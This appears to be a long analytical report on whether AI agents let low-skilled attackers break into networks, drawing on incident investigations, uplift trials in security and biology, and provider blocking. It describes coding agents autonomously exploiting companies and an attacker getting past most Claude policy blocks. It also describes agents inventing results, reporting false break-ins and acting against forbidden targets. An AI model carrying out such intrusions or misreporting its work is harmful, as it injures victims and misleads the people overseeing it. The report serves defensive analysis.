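The clearest evidence that AI can substitute for expertise comes from OALABS, a group of security researchers. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions in which one man directed two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to attack other people's networks. The sessions, which OALABS analysed in June 2026, document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

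In many cases the operator gave Claude a vague instruction, and Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, confirmed that it had got in and collected data on its own. After each successful break-in, it also wrote a report that estimated what the stolen data was worth. OALABS concluded that the operator "did not need to be an expert operator", because Claude supplied much of the planning and technical work that he seemed unable to do himself.

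Nothing in the sessions confirms that he made any money. He could have sold data without telling the agents, so this doesn't prove he failed. But failure would fit the pattern in the romance scams, where syndicates kept the final stage for experienced staff. Finding a buyer or persuading a victim to pay is a different job from breaking in. The agent's valuations were also hard to check, since only a buyer's offer could confirm them.

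The description "low-skilled" also needs some care. He ran the agents on a server he had broken into, so either he could already do some hacking or an agent had done it for him. His short instructions, like the bulk mailer's, are weak evidence that he lacked skill. He also revealed his identity to Claude, but that suggests carelessness more than technical ignorance.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes operators who seemed to depend on AI for much more basic tasks. One was a seller in the United Kingdom who had advertised ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged the ransomware capable, but thought the seller could not write its complex parts or find faults in it without Claude.

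A seller of ransomware can need less skill than a gang that uses it, because buyers pay before they know whether it works. Sicarii and VECT show that a fatal fault in ransomware can stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic gives no sales figures and describes no attack by a buyer, so its case is good evidence that an unskilled person can offer ransomware for sale, but weaker evidence that users make any money from it.

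The report's other example is a group of North Korean workers who got remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities, to earn money for their government. North Korea used to train such workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy. The workers in Anthropic's records apparently couldn't write code, find errors or send a professional message without Claude. They still passed interviews and kept their jobs, some reportedly at Fortune 500 companies.

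Various kinds of programming made up 90% of the workers' activity on Claude, and interview preparation made up the other 10%. In Anthropic's reconstructed examples, the workers ask what a line of code means, how to use an email program, and what a smiley face is.

A remote job is unusual in that the employer judges the code for a worker who can't. Colleagues review the work and send comments, which the worker can pass to Claude, so the employer, who is the victim, notices many of the mistakes. This probably helps explain how people with so little ability could last in these jobs. It also means we can learn little from their success about crimes in which nobody sends the operator corrections.

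Providers' records can also make people look less skilled than they are, because the records contain only the tasks people wanted help with. In the same report, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who understood Windows internals well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. The evidence that the North Korean workers lacked skill is stronger, since few competent programmers would ask such elementary questions. Even so, Anthropic's description of their "complete dependency" on AI is an inference, because nobody observed what they would have done without Claude.

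### The case for expertise

By contrast, Cisco Talos concluded from its session logs that an operator's results with AI depend largely on existing skill. Novices' projects technically worked but did little, while skilled operators built highly effective tools for breaking into systems or repeatedly found previously unknown software flaws.

Talos rated four of the operators, including the bulk mailer, as better at running their kind of operation than at programming. This suggests that AI made up for weak programming more easily than for ignorance of the business. The pattern could also reflect which operators Talos reports on, because a person with neither ability might never produce anything worth writing about.

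The difference is clearest in bug bounty programmes, where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. One apparently legitimate researcher used AI to compile more than 40 findings, each with its own evidence. Others, who seemed to have little experience, told the AI to find something serious and then had it write and submit the reports. Talos expected these reports to have little value and their senders to be unable to answer follow-up questions. It doesn't report how the companies judged them.

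Talos's conclusion is somewhat circular, because an operator whose project keeps breaking in the logs looks unskilled partly because of those failures. The method therefore built in some link between skill and success.

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), an analysis from a Washington research institute, argues that skill matters because generated code still needs human expertise to be effective, and less skilled operators "frequently lack the ability to recognize mistakes in model ...". On this account, moderately skilled groups gain the most, because they know enough to check and use what AI gives them but used to lack the resources to work quickly and on a large scale. Elite state hackers gain less because they could already do most of this.

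CSIS bases its claim about moderately skilled groups on a forecast by the security company CrowdStrike, which considered them "highly likely" to benefit most. CSIS cites no measurement of how often unskilled operators miss errors.

CSIS also counts North Korea among the groups that can validate AI output. Its main example is the remote-worker scheme, but Anthropic considered the scheme's workers unable to write code. Both accounts could be right if the workers have competent managers. But the scheme may equally be an exception to CSIS's rule, with the employers validating the output instead.

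### A risk score for 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that technical skill was only weakly related to how much risk an account posed, which seems to contradict Talos's conclusion.

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat posed by the operator, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential harm. Traditional cyber risk formulas multiply their components instead, so a zero in any one of them makes the total zero.

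Suppose a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a dangerous program. With invented numbers, the account might get 0 for threat, because the beginner meant no harm, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for potential harm. Multiplying these gives 0, but adding them gives 55. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that such cases would stand out. As a result, the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so an account with no victims can still score highly.

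The score included the operator's technical sophistication, so Guru and colleagues removed that component and calculated its correlation with the rest of the score. The correlation coefficient, r, was 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line. A straight-line relationship with skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in the remaining score (the square of r). More skilled operators tended to score higher, but knowing only an operator's skill would allow little more than a rough guess at the remaining score.

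The number of different techniques an operator used was no better at predicting the risk score (r = 0.27). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Using AI inside a network the operator had already entered was a better marker of risk. The 54 accounts that used AI to move from one machine to others averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

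The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think the operators moved towards riskier activities without becoming more skilled, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

These findings are compatible with Talos's, because Talos judged the quality of what operators achieved, while Guru and colleagues judged how worrying the AI's help was. The novice with the traffic-flooding tools did badly by Talos's standard, since the tools were faulty and the novice couldn't fix them. The same case could get a high risk score, because the purpose was plain and the model wrote nearly everything. An expert might do the reverse, producing an excellent tool with almost no help from the model. If less able people need more help, the part of the score that reflects the model's contribution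 will tend to be higher for them, which would weaken the correlation even if experts got much better results.

The choice of accounts could weaken it further, because Guru and colleagues kept only banned accounts with detailed evidence of malicious activity. A novice with trivial requests was unlikely to be included, so the novices in the study were probably more worrying than novices in general.

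Guru and colleagues lack the evidence to conclude that the operators who get "the most uplift" from AI are not necessarily the more skilled ones. Their records cover only what people did with AI, and measuring uplift requires a trial in which some participants work without it.

### Trials on security tasks

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned to study less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted a range of hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without.

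*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI made no statistically significant difference. Participants generally struggled even with its help, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. This favours the view that AI can't make up for missing expertise, at least for the systems those participants used.

Sperisen and colleagues, however, no longer think the result describes the present. They then compared AI agents with human participants and concluded that the systems of April 2026 make hacking capabilities much more widely available than those of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. An agent can do the work itself, as the OALABS attacker's agents did. But an agent's performance does not show exactly what a novice using it would achieve, since the novice may interfere or give up too soon.

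In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by trying to break into systems with the owner's permission, performed with and without a coding agent. The researchers paired the testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair the agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a practice network, and earned one to eight points for each weakness they demonstrated. The researchers also let the agent try once by itself.

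| Measure | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Average number of accepted findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Average actions against forbidden targets | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

In this trial, the tester with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Ordinary testers gained the most, with the median score rising from 13 to 56.5, but the best performance came from someone working without AI. The unassisted testers also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, 11 of them of high or critical severity.

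The agent scored more points than the average tester using it, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI can get further together than separately. The agent's single run is weak evidence for that, because 7 of the 20 assisted testers didn't get beyond the outer part either. If the agent had the same chance of success as those 20 testers, it would fail 35% of the time.

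All 40 testers got into the outer network, with or without AI, so they were not beginners. Their results fit CSIS's view that people with moderate skill have much to gain, but they can't show how a beginner would have done.

Competition results point in the same direction. Hack The Box, a company that runs security contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges over three days. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* calls this possibly the largest "controlled dataset" of its kind. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the weak teams that chose to rely on it may already have differed from other weak teams.

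### Trials in biology

The largest laboratory trial found little benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, for which the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks relevant to biological misuse. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet and leading AI models.

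Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate relative to the control group's runs from about a quarter to more than two and a half times.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, but the pooled analysis was not planned in advance, and its interval is also consistent with no benefit.

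AI made a much bigger difference to tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific and programming backgrounds, worked either with AI or without it throughout.

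After statistical adjustment, novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones), and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that the experts had taken without AI.

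The two trials used models from the same period, so the kind of task probably explains most of the difference. In the computer-based study, participants could submit the AI's answers, but in the laboratory, a correct instruction helped only those who could carry it out by hand. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported better results for novices, which are more worrying for security. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* says that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan. The institute also found that novices with AI "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks. This shows that some did succeed, but not how many would have failed without AI.

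Models have improved a great deal since summer 2025, so Active Site's result is a poor estimate of what a novice could do today. The result is better as evidence that models' high scores on written tests can greatly overstate how much they help people in practice.

### When the person makes the result worse

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often outscored novices using AI. On one test the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%, and on another the scores were 61% and 42%. The novices would probably have scored higher if they had simply copied a good model's answers.

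The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many subjects, on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. This comparison is the least reliable, because a few participants had found questions from the test online and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. On one other test, the novices and the average model were nearly tied.

About 83% of the novices with AI tried to verify its answers, and roughly half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. Checking helps only if the checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, which these participants often couldn't do.

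In an invented example, an AI system answers 60% of questions correctly, and a novice working alone answers 5% correctly. If the novice overrules a quarter of the system's answers at random, the combined score falls to about 46%. If the novice instead spots every wrong answer and overrules only those, the score rises to just 62%, because nearly all the novice's replacements are also wrong. Spotting an error does little for the score unless someone can also correct it, though an operator who knows that an answer is wrong can at least avoid acting on it.

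Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those with AI were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. Equally certain participants without AI were right 35% of the time, so AI reduced overconfidence, but most of it remained.

Something similar happened in the Active Site laboratory, where the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner than those without it, but the two groups' requests were right about equally often. The participants with AI lacked the knowledge to catch its mistakes before acting on them. By the end of the trial, they thought AI had helped them less than they had believed in the second week, while those without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped.

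### Asking, noticing and repairing

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, tried to separate skill in using AI from knowledge of the subject. They studied 41 of the 95 people who took part in a 24-hour security contest at a university and gave them an AI assistant that recorded their conversations with it.

Of the participants who knew little about security but had plenty of experience with AI, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Among those who lacked both security knowledge and AI experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. Experience with AI therefore seemed to make up for much of the missing security knowledge. Only three people had reasonable security knowledge but little AI experience, and two of them solved no more than one challenge.

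The measure of AI experience makes this result harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues asked people how many security challenges they had already solved with AI, so anyone with a high score had also practised on security challenges. Skill with AI and skill in security are also hard to separate in principle, because a person has to know something about a problem to ask a good question about it. One complete beginner used the assistant as a teacher and solved several challenges, but said afterwards that the greatest difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

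Participants barely checked the AI's suggestions. Most had said before the contest that they wanted to understand generated code before running it, but during the contest participants rejected fewer than 1% of the commands and code the assistant suggested, and typically reported the result back 23 seconds later. They had some reason to skip checks, since a failed attempt at a puzzle does little harm and running the code is itself a kind of test. But on the harder challenges, people with little security knowledge kept working on approaches that could never have succeeded.

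Agents working alone on the same challenges avoided many of these problems. The best of 12 combinations of agent and model scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, using a model that the participants also had. One of the weakest combinations scored only 300. The strongest agents decided for themselves what to try next, so their operators needed much less skill in asking.

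The professional testers intervened often, but rarely to correct the agent. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions by the 20 testers who had the agent. The testers told the agent what to do next in 544 of these and pointed out an error in only 40. Either the agent made few errors or the testers missed many of them.

Testers with AI seem to have missed a fair number of bad findings when they wrote their final reports. Expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings these testers submitted, because the evidence didn't support them or they repeated other findings. AI wasn't the only cause, since the paper's totals imply that the reviewers also rejected about 19% of the findings from testers without it. But the testers with AI submitted so many more findings that they had about four times as many rejected, roughly 105 compared with 27.

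One episode from the trial shows how a person can notice a problem and leave an agent to fix it. A tester knew from experience that an attempt was taking the agent too long, and asked it to investigate. The agent found the cause, changed its approach and succeeded. The tester did not need to know how to fix the problem, but a beginner who did not know how long the attempt should take would have had no reason to ask.

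Fixing problems is probably the operator skill that AI replaces most easily. Transformer reports that the UK institute found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts when laboratory experiments went wrong. Somebody still has to notice the problem, and how hard that is depends on the task. The OALABS attacker's agents could confirm a break-in by getting in, so his lack of knowledge mattered little there. Neither he nor Claude could check Claude's estimate of the stolen data's value so directly.

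## When software takes over the checking

Software has taken over the work of confirming break-ins much more successfully than that of pricing stolen data. Some checks have a clear result, such as whether a login works or an email bounces, while others need judgement, such as whether a document is valuable or a target is worth the risk.

Suppose a gardening club's secretary has an agent book speakers for next year's meetings. If it has the wrong address for someone, the message bounces, and the agent can look for another address without asking her. But if it invites a man whose last talk bored half the members, it gets no error message. He accepts, the agent reports a success, and she finds out only if she reads the list of speakers.

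An agent can make both kinds of decision, but the consequences of a mistake differ. When an attempt plainly fails, the agent can try something else, so one that fails eleven times out of twelve can still be useful if it recognises the one success. A poor judgement produces no obvious failure to prompt another attempt. The agent could ask another model whether the speaker was a good choice, but that model would have no first-hand experience of his talks either.

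Some results are clear but come late. Stolen data either sells or doesn't, for example, but that may only become known weeks after the agent has finished its work.

Four cases from 2026 show how much of the checking operators have left to agents, and with what results.

| Case | What the person did | What the AI did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's case, published in July | Gave one known instruction and ran other attacks by hand | Chose targets, attacked them, gave up and chose others | No break-ins by the AI; by hand, data from 3 organisations and commands run on 11 systems |
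| Google's case, published in September | Supplied a prompt and prepared instructions | Planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details | A large-scale campaign in under six hours |
| Shopping websites, September and October | Set the goal, supplied the targets and paid for the AI | Attacked more than 1,200 sites | Reported breaches at more than 100 companies |
| Acronis's case, published in November | Built a system of 12 agents and set them to work | Attacked hundreds of organisations in 11 countries | Theft of medical and personal data |

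### An agent that chose its own targets

Unit 42 studied a Chinese-speaking operator who attacked organisations through an agent and by hand. The agent used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42 recovered one session of the agent's attacks, from 7 May 2026, which began with a single instruction.

The agent first tried a known flaw in one software product. It found 84 installations on the internet and identified one as vulnerable, but the attack failed because of how the owner had set up the software. The agent concluded that the product was not used widely enough to be worth more effort. It surveyed ten families of products and chose another product, with about 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, examined about 40, and found three running a vulnerable version. Its attacks on those three also failed, because the route in required a login. A scan of more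 than 50 others found none that were open.

All these failures had clear results, and the agent responded sensibly. In the puzzle experiment published early in the year, agents typically couldn't change their approach after an error. This agent abandoned a hopeless attack, found another, and moved on to new targets when that failed too.

The agent's judgement about what to attack is less impressive. It chose the second flaw largely because other people's attack code for it was popular and the flaw had the highest possible severity score. Neither fact shows how many installations were still vulnerable, and none of the ones the agent tried were.

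The campaign as a whole doesn't seem to have come close to succeeding, although Unit 42 says that the margin of failure was narrow. Any single target would have been susceptible with weaker settings, as Unit 42 points out, but similar obstacles stopped the agent everywhere it tried. Unit 42 also seems to overstate the time saved when it says that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. A person who took the same shortcuts, and examined only about 40 systems, would have needed far fewer hours.

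The same operator had more success by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. They also returned to a Malaysian government body over several days, refining the attack as they went. But Unit 42 counted more than 460 known targets across both methods, and the 14 confirmed successes are about 3% of them.

The evidence is too limited to conclude that the operator was a better attacker than the agent. The two attacked different targets through different flaws, and only one of the agent's attack sessions survives. The operator may also have had help from AI in the manual attacks. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used OpenAI's Codex in the folders where they developed attack code, though it recovered no conversations.

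The operator's absence is uncertain too. UT Austin's summary, *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, says the operator sent one instruction "and walked away". Unit 42 says only that it could not recover any further input, so the operator may have sent more or watched the agent's progress without intervening.

The agent's most damaging mistake produced no error message. While carrying out a command from the operator, it opened their entire workspace to the internet, including the logs that Unit 42 used to reconstruct the case. The file sharing worked, but apparently nobody considered whether that folder was safe to share, which was a question of judgement.

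### Break-ins at about $50 each

A campaign against shopping websites had much better results, at least according to its own records. The operator used Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates several agents working towards a goal. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) of the security company NorForge describes more than 20 Cairn control panels, probably in criminal use, that their owners had left open to anyone on the internet. He linked 14 of the panels, with more than 1,100 projects, to one Chinese-speaking group or person.

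Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the attacks to a single hacker. From 25 September, the hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. They breached sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

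The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Fagerland thinks software also fed most of the targets into the system, after an automated check that the shops were real. Cairn lets a person add hints while the agents work, but the published accounts don't show that this hacker did so.

The agents also handled failures that would have stopped a simpler program. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems. After hours of trial and error, they reported getting in through one of those. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades' experience, told Reuters that a beginner would not find that sort of solution.

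He estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or $50 per successful break-in. The $50 includes failed attempts; the hacker spent only about $4 on each site tried. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that costs like these fundamentally change the economics of such attacks (*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, 2026).

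Suppose the hacker had paid someone $30 an hour to spend ten minutes reviewing each of the 1,200 attempts. That would have cost $6,000, more than the AI itself, and raised the cost per break-in from $50 to $110. The reviewer would have had to more than double the number of break-ins to bring it back to $50.

This hacker can't have done much supervising, although Forlini's article in Fortune includes a description of hackers as "AI agent babysitters". Successful projects took just under 23 hours on average, so 100 of them would take about 2,300 hours in total. Three weeks is only 504 hours, so several projects must have been running at once, even without counting the failures.

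### How many of the break-ins were real

The price per break-in is less certain than it looks. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that the control panels showed no totals for AI use, so outsiders can't check the $5,000 figure. The figure also covers only the AI, not the hacker's time or the cost of making money from the access.

The number of successes is uncertain for a different reason. It is clear whether a break-in worked, but the agents themselves recorded the results, and Cairn marked its own goals as met. Reuters identified the victims from these records. Fagerland himself confirmed one claimed intrusion, at a seller of hardware parts. A few of the companies acknowledged a breach, but most did not reply to Reuters.

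As with drafts of text, undetected errors make up a larger share of recorded successes when real successes are rare. Suppose the agents really got into 80 of the 1,200 sites and wrongly recorded a success at 2% of the others. That would add about 22 false successes, more than a fifth of all those recorded, and each real break-in would have cost about $63. These numbers are invented, and the true error rate could be lower. But in other attacks, including the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, agents have reported successes that never happened.

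Even a real break-in may be of little use to the hacker, and its usefulness is harder to judge than whether it succeeded. Fagerland thought the hacker wanted lasting access to payment systems to make money later. SharkNinja said the intrusion affected a separate site carrying only product support information. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Companies have a reason to play down a breach, but if SharkNinja's account is right, the agents met their goal but did little for the hacker's apparent purpose.

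### Six hours to steal login details

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a faster operation. According to CyberInsider, a financially motivated attacker used several coordinated agents to build and launch a large-scale theft of login details in less than six hours. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud account and combined an AI coding assistant with a prompt and agent instructions prepared in advance.

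ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* gives the AI a larger role, reporting that attackers also used agents for the initial break-in, before the agents planned, built and carried out the campaign. Either way, a person had decided what kind of operation to run and had prepared instructions. The six hours probably don't include that preparation.

CyberInsider says that such systems can handle failures on their own. The bulk mailer, by contrast, had spent much of five long sessions telling an AI system that something was broken. Software that can detect its own errors and try again makes most of those messages unnecessary, which helps to explain how a whole campaign could take only an afternoon.

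A person could have made several important decisions during the six-hour operation without slowing it down much, since reviews in GTG-1002 took only minutes each. The operation's speed alone therefore doesn't show that nobody was supervising it.

Login details are also unusually easy to verify. SecurityBrief US quotes Google describing a move from malware that passively collects logins to "offensive agentic harvesting". Harvesting covers only the collecting. Somebody still has to decide which accounts are worth using or selling, since a working login may belong to an empty account.

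### Twelve agents with orders not to disturb

The operator in the last case tried to leave nearly everything to agents. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 investigation by the cybersecurity company Acronis, describes one person in Taiwan who ran 12 agents with overlapping roles. Some built and maintained the system, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The agents targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including government emergency services, banks, universities and gambling sites. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers, and the theft of medical and personal data.

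The operator had told the agents not to bother them. Acronis considers this a mistake because the agents passed over potentially lucrative targets they judged out of scope, including a military base in Honduras.

The agents may have been right to reject the base, since a criminal who wanted money without trouble might well avoid military targets. Acronis could not establish what the operator wanted, beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible and presumably making money from it, so there is no clear standard for judging the decision. But under those orders the agents had no reason to ask the operator, and a rejected target is easy to overlook, like the duplicates that an agent misses in a membership list.

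The agents also made up results, strayed from their tasks and produced more material than one person could handle. If each agent produced ten minutes of reading every hour, one person could keep up with six agents only by reading constantly. Twelve agents would produce two hours of reading every hour, so the operator would fall steadily further behind.

An order not to disturb the operator solves that problem only by removing the check. In the shopping campaign, agents at least tested whether they had gained access, but output that nobody reads and no test can verify goes unchecked.

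Some of the mistakes were due to the models. Commercial models refused to take part in the actual attacks, so weaker ones did that work. Better models would probably have made up less, but they would not necessarily have produced less output to read.

### Google's assessment in November 2026

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced a report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, published on 16 November. According to Markovic's summary, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), several groups had let agents carry out whole stages of live attacks. In at least one operation, according to Google, AI found software weaknesses and exploited them "without a human in the loop for the first time". The system could turn a newly released security fix into an attack on people who had not yet installed it.

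This stage is natural to automate because an attack on software either works or fails. Google's evidence came from a server that the operator had left exposed. It held the system of agents and data stolen from victims, but also other attack tools, so the stolen data alone doesn't prove that the agents' attacks succeeded. A note on the server called the system a pilot, which suggests that the operator was still testing it.

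Google claims more in its headline than in its formal assessment. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that Google's analysts place the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The two descriptions are compatible if AI ran the middle stages while a person started the operation and used the results. They also fit the public record, in which semi-autonomous attacks still outnumber fully autonomous ones, although both kinds have become more common since 2024.

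Mancini also mentions the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which had no malicious operator and so was not misuse.

Markovic also reports that defenders have to deal with a flood of AI-generated attack code that doesn't work, although people claim it does. Running the code would expose the failure, so whoever released it either hadn't run it or didn't care that it failed. A check with a clear result is easy to automate, but it still may not be run.

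Google also says that the current systems "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. An agent can see immediately how many targets it has tried, but it gets almost no feedback on whether it is staying hidden, because it seldom receives an error message when a defender notices it. Google expects attacks to become stealthier and to involve people less as the tools and models improve. It may be right about both, but the four cases suggest that stealth will be harder to leave to an agent working alone.

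### What people still did

A person chose the aim in all four cases, though agents chose some of the targets. The hacker who targeted shops supplied a list of them, whereas Unit 42's operator let the agent pick both the product to attack and the installations to try. The aim also determines what counts as success, so an agent whose goal is to get into a website will stop once it is in, even if it finds only appliance manuals.

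Somebody also had to get access to the AI. The shopping hacker ran up a bill of about $5,000 for models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. Other attackers make their victims pay for the AI. SecurityBrief US describes an attacker who got into an organisation's cloud account, switched on its AI services and applied for more computing hardware to run them.

People still dealt with some failures, but fewer than the operators in the Talos logs did. Agents retried attacks and changed targets without help, while the operator Unit 42 described worked by hand on the Malaysian government body for days, partly because that operator judged this particular victim worth the trouble. The agent had decided within a single session that the first product it chose was not.

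eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* describes another attack, also studied by Unit 42, in which agents evaluated their results and made new plans as they went. The attacker then had an agent write an 80-page report on dozens of weaknesses that the attack had exploited. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, called it "a human-directed intrusion" in which AI managed the tactical work that the attacker had delegated. An 80-page report supports that description, since it suggests that the attacker expected a person to read it.

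Turning access into money remained the least automated part of these attacks. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the shopping hacker's agents took, and Fagerland inferred from the choice of targets that the hacker planned to profit later. Claims Journal reports that Gambit Security, which also investigated the Mexican break-ins, documented an agent-driven campaign in September that got closer to a profit, breaching 25 companies and stealing at least 600,000 credit card records. A person still has to use or sell card records to make money from them. Another hacker Fagerland observed tried to avoid that step by telling agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

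Sometimes the attacker has hardly anything left to convert. In October, an attacker using an autonomous agent got into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform. Forlini reports that the attack affected 1.4% of its users and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. The agent didn't need to judge what the accounts were worth, because each payment either succeeded or failed.

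## Where defenders can act

When operators leave the checking to AI agents, defenders have fewer human decisions to interfere with. But the operators still need access to a model and have to rely on its reports, and somebody has to collect the proceeds. Providers, organisations under attack, investigators and the police can each intervene at some of these points. Controlled experiments support some of these interventions, but there is almost no evidence that others help.

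### Blocking and banning at the provider

An operator who uses a provider's model has to send it every request, including those to repair something that failed. A long series of requests may look suspicious even if a single one looks harmless. The novice with the traffic-flooding tools had to return to the model for each repair, and its replies contained stronger objections as the purpose became clearer.

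Suppose each request has a 1% chance of revealing the operator's purpose. Five requests would reveal it about 5% of the time, and 120 requests, about the number the Mexican attacker made per agency, would reveal it about 70% of the time. These figures treat the requests as independent, which they are not. A provider that considers the whole conversation can do better, because later requests help to explain earlier ones. But if an operator's first 20 requests look like ordinary security work, the next 20 may well too.

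In June 2026, Guru and colleagues described Anthropic's response to what it had learned from the 832 banned accounts. Anthropic had begun automatically blocking plainly prohibited requests to its most capable models, such as requests to develop ransomware or extract data in bulk. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, it had begun using a verification programme for security professionals. It was also developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack by themselves.

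The number of bans measures how much misuse Anthropic found, but not how many attacks the bans prevented, because a banned operator may open another account or switch to another model.

The break-ins at 14 companies are the most difficult case for defenders who rely on blocking. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* counts nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex in more than 1,000 sessions, and the attacker got past most of them. According to Help Net Security, most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. The models often correctly recognised that this was unlikely to be legitimate work, but the data had already been stolen by then.

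Ten blocks in 1,000 sessions is about 1% per session, and less per output, since a session contains many outputs. Musser estimated that a provider would need to detect about 4% of a propagandist's outputs to remove the financial incentive to use AI. That estimate assumes that each detection closes the account, whereas a block stops only one request, so the blocks hindered the attacker even less than the difference in rates suggests.

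The count covers formal policy blocks, so it may leave out times when a model declined in conversation. The recovered folders also held older sessions from a web developer whose copy of Claude the attacker had stolen. OALABS calls all 1,000 "attacker sessions", but if some were the developer's, the attacker's rate of blocks was a little higher. The attacker was using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old when OALABS published, so we can learn little from the count about how well the blocking that Anthropic announced in June works.

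Stricter blocking would also stop more requests from defenders. OALABS ran into several policy blocks while using Claude to build a tool for reading the attacker's logs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts a more urgent case from July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company's security team asked Claude to analyse the attack logs, but the requests were blocked because the logs contained live attack commands. A block that slows an attacker by a few minutes may slow an investigator, who is in more of a hurry, by just as much.

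### Checking who is asking

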